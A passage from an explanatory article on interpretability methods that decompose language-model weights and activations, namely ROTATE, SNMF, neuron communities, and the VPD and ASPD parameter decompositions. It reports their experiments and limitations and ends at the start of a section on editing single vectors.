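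Most of these words are far from the top of the neuron's ordinary vocabulary ranking. For 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the first 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that channels do more than reorder the usual list. But randomly chosen tokens would have a similar median rank, so a themed channel alone doesn't show that the neuron has anything to do with the theme. Showing that requires tests of the neuron's behaviour.

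### Testing the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B models. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and from texts that aligned with it. Finding the channels requires no text, but describing them this way does. Faithfulness is the share of descriptions that passed the test with 40 matching and 40 neutral sentences.

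To test completeness, they took texts that strongly activated a neuron and found the channel most aligned with each text. They then gave a language model the text and five descriptions, one of that channel and four of channels from other neurons, and asked it to choose the description that best explained the activation.

The comparison method took the 15 SAE directions most aligned with the neuron's gate vector. It used two sources of descriptions, and the table gives the better of the two scores.

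| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

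Across both sources of descriptions, the SAE scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 for faithfulness and from 0.36 to 0.49 for completeness. ROTATE scored higher in every layer, though part of its lead in completeness may come from having up to 50 channels to match with a text, compared with 15 SAE directions. The SAEs were also trained to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to decompose neurons. The results favour ROTATE for describing a neuron's weights, but they don't show that its directions are generally better than SAE features. FastICA, an older method that also searches for directions with high kurtosis, scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness on a smaller sample of Gemma neurons.

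Avrahamy and colleagues chose these layers because their weights align well with the vocabulary. In other layers, ROTATE's faithfulness was between 0.43 and 0.50, and its completeness fell as low as 0.36 in layer 8 of Llama. They acknowledge that the method would miss functions that words cannot express.

Language models judged completeness and also compared descriptions of whole neurons. ROTATE's descriptions, which Avrahamy and colleagues built from many channels, usually beat the strongest rival, the automated descriptions by Choi and colleagues. The margin was widest for moderately strong activations, where ROTATE won 63% to 69% of the time. On the strongest activations, ROTATE was nearly tied with descriptions that combined activating texts with an ordinary vocabulary projection. Three people annotated 50 cases of each judging task, and a statistical test supported using the language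 models in place of human annotators.

### Removing one channel

If a channel really is one of a neuron's functions, removing it should disable that function and leave the others alone. For a channel $v$ scaled to length one, the edited weight vector is

$$w_{\text{ablated}} = w - (w\cdot v)\,v$$

This subtracts the part of $w$ that points along $v$. For a gate vector, the edited neuron's response to a residual stream $x$, before the nonlinearity, is

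$$w_{\text{ablated}}\cdot x = w\cdot x - (w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$$

Avrahamy and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that most activated each neuron and, for each text, removed the channel most aligned with it. The neuron's activation fell towards zero, but removing other channels barely changed it.

Part of this result follows from the formula. Suppose $w\cdot x$ is 5 and $w\cdot v$ is 0.6. If $v\cdot x$ is 8, removing the channel lowers the response to 0.2, but if $v\cdot x$ is 0.5, the response only falls to 4.7. Choosing the channel with the largest $v\cdot x$ therefore tends to select the one whose removal lowers the response most. The test is still informative, because several channels could have shared the response to a text, in which case removing any of them would have had a noticeable effect.

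Value vectors need a different test because an active neuron writes all its output channels at once. Avrahamy and colleagues gave the model a short prompt that repeats words ("cat→cat", "hello→hello"), replaced the next word's embedding with the value vector, and had the model generate text. They then measured the share of generated tokens that were among a channel's top 50. Removing that channel from the value vector reduced this share by 87% to 90% on average, and in one example from about 18% to about 2%.

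Removing a different channel raised the share by 14% to 24% on average, perhaps because the remaining channels had less competition. But the standard deviations were 55 to 60 percentage points, so individual removals often had large effects on other channels, in either direction, and the channels are less independent than they appear from the average.

The test also treats the value vector as a word, which never happens in ordinary use. Value vectors are so much shorter than Gemma's embeddings that the researchers multiplied them by 400 before inserting them. The results describe what a single neuron responds to and what its value vector encodes, but they do not show whether removing a channel would change the model's answers to ordinary questions.

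### Neurons that are active together

A concept may also depend on several neurons, each of which contributes to other concepts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) searched neuron activations for such groups in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*.

Run a model on some text and put the activations of one MLP layer into a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices:

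$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y_{ij} \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a pattern of activation across neurons, and the entries of $Y$ give the amount of each feature at each token. These amounts cannot be negative, so a feature can be present or absent but not subtracted. The entries of $Z$ can have either sign, as activations do in gated models.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with a drinks pattern of $(2, 1, 0)$ and a months pattern of $(0, 1, 3)$. Text about drinks might produce activations of $(4, 2, 0)$, which is twice the drinks pattern, and text about months $(0, 2, 6)$, which is twice the months pattern. Text about both might produce $(2, 2, 3)$, the sum of the two patterns. The middle neuron's activation is 2 in all three cases, so the subject can be identified from the three activations together but not from that neuron alone.

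Shafran and colleagues find the matrices by starting with random numbers and alternating between two updates. They hold $Y$ fixed and calculate the $Z$ that best reconstructs $A$, then hold $Z$ fixed and adjust $Y$ while keeping it nonnegative. During training they also set all but the largest 1% of each feature's entries to zero, which leaves roughly 140 neurons per feature in Llama-3.1-8B. For the much smaller GPT-2, they keep 5%.

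Unlike a typical SAE direction, each feature corresponds to a known combination of value vectors. If $z_j$ is the feature's entry for neuron $j$, the direction it writes to the residual stream is

$$f = \sum_j z_j v_j$$

Researchers can project this direction onto the vocabulary or use it to choose what to remove from the weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses SNMF features to erase concepts, while other methods use SAE features.

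### Detection and steering with SNMF

Shafran and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small on 200 sentences about 20 concepts, written by a language model. They extracted 100 to 400 features per layer and had GPT-4o-mini name each one from the tokens with the largest entries in $Y$. One feature in Llama's first layer was for "resonate" and its variants, and one in layer 23 was for historical documentation.

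More than three quarters of the features matched five new sentences about their named concept better than five neutral ones, compared with about half expected if the names were unrelated to the features. The scores were roughly similar to those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than those of small SAEs that the researchers had trained on the same 200 sentences. The researchers think more tuning might improve the small SAEs.

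To test whether the features affect what the model writes, they adjusted each one while the model continued the phrase "I think that", trying seven strengths in both directions. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. Judged by each feature's best result, SNMF outperformed both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

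The comparison with the public SAEs may favour SNMF, because SNMF's features came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts. The SAE features were sampled at random from dictionaries trained on much broader text, and some of their concepts may be harder to express after "I think that". The comparison with the supervised method is fairer, because the researchers built supervised directions for both SNMF's concepts and the SAEs'. The experiment steered activations rather than editing weights.

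The factorisation also depends on the text and the number of features, and different starting values may give different results. In layer 12 of Gemma, extracting more features worsened the detection scores, possibly because there were not enough distinct concepts for the extra features to represent. Shafran and colleagues tested at most a few hundred features per layer, so it is unclear how the method would perform at the scale of the largest SAEs.

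### A hierarchy of weekdays

SNMF can be applied again to its own features. Shafran and colleagues did this with activations from GPT-2 small on sentences about units of time, extracting 400 features, then 200, 100 and 50. Features for individual days merged into features for the middle or end of the week, and these merged into one for days of the week in general.

The features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays. Strengthening the core neurons in GPT-2 large raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and, across the seven tests, lowered 40 of the 42 logits for other days.

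Some groups of neurons work mainly by suppressing alternatives. The neurons exclusive to Tuesday raised its own logit by only 0.5 but lowered those of the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. Removing everything in the Tuesday feature would also remove neurons that the model uses for the other six days. This is one reason a concept with a clear name can still be hard to edit by itself.

### Groups that are enough for a prediction

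Neurons can also be grouped by their effect on predictions, whether or not their activations follow a common pattern. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* did this for Llama-3.1-8B with about ten million prompts. For each prompt, the researchers estimated how much each neuron's activation affected the model's top prediction and selected the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then grouped neurons that were selected together more often than expected from their individual frequencies.

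Each group of up to 128 neurons was tested by removing it, and by keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing them changed most predictions drastically. Keeping them and four neurons that are active on a large share of all prompts mostly preserved the predictions, even with the other 86,000 or so MLP neurons in the same six layers removed.

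Removing any one of the six neurons for "an" had almost no effect, because the others could compensate. But removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier text was enough to disrupt the prediction. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore have revealed the copying function but missed the one for "an".

At least one group passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for a random baseline. The groups only partly explain the predictions, because the rest of the model still contributes. Most of the groups have little to do with concepts like drinks. A language model classified 42.3% of them as completing common phrases and 9.0% as promoting vocabulary on a topic such as football or abstract algebra.

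Arora and colleagues also found that explanations in terms of ordinary MLP neurons needed no more components than explanations in terms of SAE features. When the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. For some behaviours, then, it may be enough to find the right group of neurons, without splitting any neuron into separate concepts.

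### What each method takes a concept to be

| Method | What it splits or groups | What it takes a concept to be | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | A weight matrix | A direction perpendicular to all the others | Concepts whose directions overlap |
| ROTATE | One neuron's weight vector | A direction that singles out a few tokens | Concepts without characteristic words |
| SNMF | One layer's activations on a set of texts | A pattern of neurons that recurs and adds to other patterns | Concepts absent from the texts |
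| Community discovery | Neurons across several layers | A small group of neurons that certain predictions depend on | Concepts that need many neurons, or neurons shared between groups |

These assumptions can give different counts of the concepts in one neuron. The Gemma neuron that responds negatively to phrases like "it wasn't until 1817" has separate output channels for "wasn't", "until" and "waiting", because each channel picks out a different set of tokens. SNMF might assign all three to one feature for delays, if the same neurons were active whenever any of the three appeared. Whether the neuron is polysemantic depends partly on whether a concept is defined as a set of similar words or as a situation in which the model uses them.

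## Decomposing whole weight matrices by their effect on the output

Community discovery judges a group of neurons by how the model's predictions change without it, but it can only group neurons that already exist. Parameter decomposition applies a similar test to pieces of weight matrices that need not line up with neurons. For a matrix $W$ with input $x$, it looks for a sum

$$W = \sum_c o_c r_c^\top + \Delta, \qquad Wx = \sum_c (r_c\cdot x)\,o_c + \Delta x$$

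Each term $o_c r_c^\top$ is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that reads one direction, $r_c$, and writes another, $o_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ is the remainder. The neurons of an MLP layer already split its output matrix in this way, with their value vectors as the $o_c$, but a subcomponent can also read a combination of neurons. SVD also produces rank-one terms, but here the directions need not be orthogonal, and there can be more terms than the matrix has dimensions.

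The aim is to write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, only a few of which the model needs on any given input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

### From APD to VPD

The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Filan (2025) covers in the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. APD splits a network into components that each have as many parameters as the whole network and therefore take up as much memory. Researchers used APD mainly on toy networks.

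Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses rank-one subcomponents, which are much smaller than APD's components. It tests them by removing random amounts of those that seem unnecessary. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), SPD works on larger models than APD, is less sensitive to its settings, and better recovers the known mechanisms of toy models. Later work applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

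The company Goodfire then developed adVersarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which replaces some of SPD's random removals with a search for the most damaging ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model.

### Removing two subcomponents together or separately

VPD gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it should work equally well without it. To test these values, the method scales each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$, which can be anything from $g_c$ to 1:

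$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, o_c r_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

The mask for $\Delta$ can always be anything from 0 to 1, since the model should never need $\Delta$.

Suppose that, at some token, subcomponent A raises the logit of "coffee" by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Multiplying A by a mask $m_A$ and B by a mask $m_B$ changes the logit by $3(m_A - 1) - 3(m_B - 1) = 3(m_A - m_B)$.

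| | $m_A$ | $m_B$ | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A removed | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Only B removed | 1 | 0 | +3 |
| Half of A removed | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

A test that only removed A and B together would classify both as unnecessary. VPD's test covers every pair of values, so it classifies both as necessary. Someone relying on the first test might delete B because of what it does in text about months, assuming it was unimportant in text about drinks. That edit would make "coffee" about 20 times more likely there relative to other words.

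The stricter test also rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone, plus one more component to make the total equal the original weights. Using only the matching component would give perfect results on every training text, but the components would reveal nothing about how the model works. The decomposition fails VPD's test because switching some of the other components back on ruins the output.

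If two subcomponents back each other up, so that either is enough for a prediction, VPD can satisfy its test by marking only one as necessary. Its list of necessary subcomponents can therefore omit some that the model also uses. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, in the pathways they trace, far fewer subcomponents are sufficient for an output than are involved in computing it. The behaviour might therefore survive if someone deleted only the listed subcomponents.

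Random masks can easily miss a bad combination. If there were 100 pairs like A and B, with members contributing +0.1 and −0.1 instead of ±3, random masks would typically change the logit by about 0.4, because most of the effects cancel. Removing the positive member of every pair would lower it by 10. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks only, a deliberate search could find masks that made the output worse than random.

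But an unrestricted search would be too strict a test. In a model with superposition, many inactive features contribute small errors that normally cancel out, and the search could keep all the positive errors and remove the negative ones. VPD's evaluation therefore uses the same masking pattern on a whole batch of texts, so that it finds general faults in the decomposition rather than coincidences in one text.

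### The five terms of the loss

A separate neural network predicts the importances from the model's activations, and it trains together with the subcomponents. With the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

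The first two terms measure how much masking changes the model's predictions. Both use the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $p'$ of the masked model,

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}}$, the masks are random. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, an optimiser adjusts them by gradient ascent to make $D$ as large as possible. The random term keeps training from stalling early on, and prevents it from concentrating on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

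The third term penalises the total importance at each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}} = \text{average over tokens of } \sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, compared with 1 for full importance. By the end it adds about 0.4, which pushes small values to zero and makes the summed penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

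The fourth term encourages VPD to split subcomponents that do several jobs. A single rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated purposes, for instance one when $r_c\cdot x$ is positive and another when it is negative, as with the gated neurons that promote different words depending on the sign of their activation. The third term gives no reason to separate them, since one piece in use costs no more than another. The fourth therefore makes frequent use more expensive:

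$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \text{average over tokens of } \sum_c g_c^{\,p}\,\log_2(1+n_c)$$

where $n_c$ is the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all tokens in the batch. One subcomponent that is fully important at 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to the total before averaging. Two that are each important at 500 of those tokens add about 8,970, so splitting saves 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error and doubt that it is optimal.

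The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$, is the average squared entry of $\Delta$. It keeps the subcomponents' sum close to the original matrix.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large text collection. They then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of those weights. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 had an average importance above one in a million. The rest were practically unused. On average, 205 subcomponents across all 24 matrices had an importance above zero at each token.

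The decomposition isn't much smaller than the model. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with a total of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 of them contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. For a single token, however, 205 subcomponents contain less than 3% as many numbers as the original matrices.

Running the model on subcomponents alone, without $\Delta$, gave the following results.

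| Subcomponents used | Loss on new text | Share of training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the most direct test of whether the selected subcomponents are enough. An increase in loss of 0.23 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. That is a modest increase for a model using 2% of its active subcomponents, but the original model had already reached this loss after 12% of its training, so the selection is missing most of what the model learned in the remaining 88%.

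The search for damaging masks exposed a more serious weakness. With 20 steps of optimisation, the masked model's divergence from the original was 0.83, but it rose to 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so masking some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents is worse than replacing the model with one that assigns equal probabilities. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but argue that people who edit a model are unlikely to hit on such a combination by accident. That is plausible for an edit to one subcomponent but less certain for an edit that removes hundreds.

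Many of the subcomponents are easy to describe. In the second attention layer, one responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", another to the word "it", and another to words about time, such as "December" and "2002". Intruder detection gave a more systematic comparison with transcoders, separate networks that imitate MLP layers using many sparsely active units. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, a language model judge did about as well with VPD subcomponents as with transcoders trained to copy each layer's output, and better than with transcoders trained on the model's final predictions. Without that threshold, the judge's scores for VPD were much lower.

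Attention subcomponents often span several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, together make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention. The pair's combined effect is strongest in one head but also appears in others, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of it.

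### How many subcomponents, and which ones

With SAEs and transcoders, the number of features depends partly on how many the researcher allows. Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether VPD does the same by training it with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were in use. (This count is lower than the 10,000 above because it includes only subcomponents that are active at least once per million tokens.) By contrast, the number of transcoder units in use rose almost in proportion to the number available.

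They also matched parts between small and large versions by the similarity of their output vectors. In the per-layer transcoders, 57% of the small version's units had more than one close match in the large version, which suggests that units split as the transcoder grows. The figure for VPD was 2.7%.

That low figure could also arise because VPD subcomponents don't match well between training runs, although their number is stable. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and paired each subcomponent with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the write directions and 0.52 for the read directions. For the full rank-one matrices it was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. The usual per-layer transcoders scored 0.81.

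Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a name for a VPD subcomponent describes one way of dividing up the weights, and another run might divide the same function differently. An edit could still work, since its effect depends on the weights it changes, whether or not another run would find them.

### Closing an angle bracket

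The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v", so it must have kept track of the open bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a set of subcomponents that would still predict ">" under damaging masks, and found a set of 158. Most of these subcomponents concern closing brackets or similar symbols.

Two subcomponents in the MLP output matrices contributed most directly. Removing one from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favoured other closing symbols, such as ")", so it still seemed to represent that something was open, but not which kind of bracket.

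A search that removed all unselected subcomponents at once found a set of only 14. This smaller set predicted ">" correctly when all the others were removed but failed completely under damaging masks. It shows some of the main pathways but gives the false impression that the other subcomponents don't matter.

The larger set also showed that simple removal can be misleading. In the original model, removing the subcomponents that the second attention layer uses to write its output lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the set of 158 gave a similar probability, 0.021, under damaging masks. But when the remaining subcomponents were scaled by their importances, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the attention layer didn't matter.

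### Making every emoticon look surprised

If a subcomponent has a single function, changing its output should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model end every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". They couldn't simply make "o" follow every colon, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

In the third layer's MLP output matrix, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They picked one and kept its read direction, but replaced its write direction with the output embedding of "o":

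$$o_c r_c^\top \;\longrightarrow\; -\alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\|e_o\|}\,r_c^\top$$

Here $e_o$ is the embedding and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because $r_c\cdot x$ is negative when this subcomponent detects an emoticon. If $r_c\cdot x$ is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited subcomponent adds a vector of length 6 in the direction of "o". On text where $r_c\cdot x$ is close to zero, it adds almost nothing.

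The edit also shows how a subcomponent differs from a neuron. The columns of this matrix are value vectors, so the edit changes neuron $i$'s value vector by

$$-\,r_{c,i}\left(\alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\|e_o\|} + o_c\right)$$

where $r_{c,i}$ is the entry of the read direction for that neuron. Instead of rewriting one value vector completely, it adjusts every value vector in proportion to the neuron's role in detecting emoticons.

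The researchers compared the result with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original matrix fixed and trains a small addition to it. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon, with a penalty for changing predictions on the surrounding text. They then measured the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, and across the whole dataset wherever the subcomponent was unimportant.

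| Adapter | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | No improvement on the hand edit |
| Trained on 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

The hand edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change more cleanly. VPD gave the adapters some help, because their training examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent was important. The test cases for both methods also came from that subcomponent, so missing an emoticon that only one of the other five subcomponents responded to would not have counted as a failure. The test therefore measures control over one subcomponent more directly than control over emoticons in general.

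Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents. They also used the first editing technique they tried. The new vector may have unintended effects on the one layer that follows the edited one, so a write direction that avoided affecting that layer might have fewer side effects. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as evidence that VPD finds real parts of the model's computation, but notes that the edit still falls short of fine-tuning. The practical case for the hand edit is strongest where labelled examples are scarce, or where people need to know exactly what an edit changed.

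### Tying subcomponents to activation features

VPD evaluates a subcomponent mainly by its effect on the model's final output, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposes a more local alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which pairs every subcomponent of a matrix with one feature of the residual stream.

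ASPD learns the features much as an SAE does. A subcomponent is switched on only when its feature is active, and the active subcomponents have to reproduce the matrix's output:

$$\hat y = \sum_c s_c\,(r_c\cdot x)\,o_c, \qquad s_c = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if feature } c \text{ is active}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training minimises

$$\|Wx-\hat y\|^2 + \|h - Dz\|^2$$

The first term compares outputs at the matrix itself instead of at the end of the model. The second is the usual SAE error for reconstructing $h$, here the residual stream. On average, 32 features are active per token.

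ASPD drops VPD's requirements that the subcomponents add up to $W$ and that the model tolerate every combination of removals. Dropping the second requirement matters for edits because the switches $s_c$ are not part of the model's weights. Subtracting $o_c r_c^\top$ from $W$ therefore subtracts $(r_c\cdot x)\,o_c$ at every token, including those where the decomposition had the subcomponent switched off. ASPD's training doesn't directly limit the damage at those tokens.

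Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They compared ASPD with VPD and with PD Transcoder, a simpler version of their method in which a single vector both detects the feature and serves as the read direction. The intruder detection scores are below, where guessing gives 0.20.

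| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importances of 0.1 or less | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

VPD scored exactly at chance on Gemma-2-2B, and the threshold that had helped in Goodfire's study made little difference. Its subcomponents in Gemma also activated on many of the same tokens. The average overlap between two subcomponents' token sets was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

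Poor tuning may partly explain the failure. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the learning rates and the penalty on total importance usually need careful adjustment for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same values for all three. Cao's group also tried a version that adjusted the sparsity penalty automatically, and it performed no better. Adding ASPD's local training signal and applying the 0.1 threshold raised VPD's scores to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. VPD evidently doesn't transfer to larger models without further work, but the experiment doesn't rule out that such work could succeed.

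Cao and colleagues also checked whether a subcomponent's effect matches the texts that activate it. They trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output, found the SAE feature that each subcomponent affected most, and had a language model rate from 1 to 3 how similar the texts activating the two were. ASPD's ratings were higher than those for random pairs by 1.02 on GPT-2, 0.61 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. VPD's advantage over random pairs was between −0.02 and 0.31. Even with ASPD, the texts that activate a subcomponent can be a weak guide to its effect on the output.

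### Deleting subcomponents in larger models

To test edits, Cao and colleagues picked a feature of the separate SAE, deleted the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on it, and ran the edited model on a million tokens. They measured what share of the total change in SAE activations fell on the chosen feature, and compared it with the share after deleting the same number of randomly chosen subcomponents.

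| Method | Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | Share on target | 4.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| | Relative to random deletion | 3.1× | 2.7× | 6.7× |
| PD Transcoder | Share on target | 4.9% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| | Relative to random deletion | 3.0× | 4.3× | 2.5× |
| VPD | Share on target | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| | Relative to random deletion | 0.9× | 0.5× | 0.9× |

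For target sets of up to 50 features in Qwen, ASPD's result was 11.1 times that of random deletion, while VPD's was 0.8 times. By this measure, choosing VPD subcomponents by their estimated effect was no better than choosing them at random.

The ratios make ASPD look more precise than it is. On Qwen, ASPD's edits put 5.3% of the change on a single target and PD Transcoder's put 5.0%, so with both methods about 95% of the change fell on other features. Their ratios differ widely because the random deletions used for comparison put roughly 0.8% on the target with ASPD and 2% with PD Transcoder.

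Some of those other features may be closely related to the target, in which case changing them would be expected and perhaps desirable. Five per cent is also a large share for one feature among 36,864. However, the test measures changes inside the model, not in its answers, so it does not show whether a user would notice the intended effect or the side effects.

Cao and colleagues tested whether VPD's requirement about removals would have helped. Training PD Transcoder with random removals lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. But dropping the requirement from VPD (with the local signal added) made its single-feature edits less precise in all three models. They left the requirement out of ASPD but accepted that it could make subcomponents easier to edit independently if someone found a way to include it.

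### Following a computation through GPT-2

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 subcomponents in total. To find those that work together, they scored how strongly subcomponent $a$ supplies a later subcomponent $b$:

$$\text{interaction}(a,b) = \text{average of } \big[s_b\,s_a\,(r_a\cdot x)\big] \times (o_a\cdot r_b)$$

The first factor is large when both are active on the same tokens, and the second when $b$ reads the direction that $a$ writes.

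They tested this on the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads that detect the repeated name and make the model less likely to predict it. Using ASPD, they found subcomponents for repeated names in one of these heads and showed that these feed into a later head that helps rule out "John". Deleting one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from that later head greatly weakened its attention to the repeated name. Other subcomponents were less specific than the researchers had hoped. One responded to the token after any name, not just after "John".

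In a middle MLP layer, ASPD linked a subcomponent that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox with another that writes towards features for news, newspapers and tabloids. This suggests how the layer gets from particular broadcasters to the general subject of news, whereas a list of promoted words would show only the output.

### Prospects for larger models

ASPD's results on Qwen-3-8B cover a single matrix, and the only whole model it has decomposed is GPT-2 small. An obvious obstacle to scaling VPD is the size of the network that predicts importances. For Goodfire's 67-million-weight model, that network had about 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger networks.

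Goodfire intends to apply VPD to larger models and expects it to need further changes, but thinks future versions will resemble the present one. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest searching for damaging masks more effectively and predicting importance more accurately. They also propose decomposing a model on only a chosen subset of text. This would miss many of the model's subcomponents, but could take much less compute for someone who wants to edit one behaviour.

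Another objection is to the assumption that each part matters only occasionally. Both penalties on importance favour subcomponents that the model needs on few tokens, which probably suits facts about a particular athlete or city. But planning or maintaining a character's goals might involve many parts that are active through most of a text. VPD can represent parts in constant use, such as the pair that attends to recent tokens. If a behaviour depended on hundreds of such parts at once, though, listing them would do little to explain it.

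People also disagree about how many separate mechanisms a network can contain. One participant in an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argued that superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, but that it can't have more circuits than weights. If this is right, a model may represent far more concepts than it has separate computations for, and many nameable concepts would have no subcomponent of their own to edit.

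Bushnaq and colleagues suggest combining the two editing approaches from the emoticon experiment. Fine-tuning would choose the new weights, but it could change only what particular subcomponents read or write. The result might have fewer side effects than a hand edit, and people could still see which parts of the model had changed.

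## Changing behaviour by strengthening or removing single vectors

The simplest weight edits don't require decomposing the matrix. Someone who has found a value vector with a clear name can strengthen, weaken or remove it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from its name.

### What each operation does

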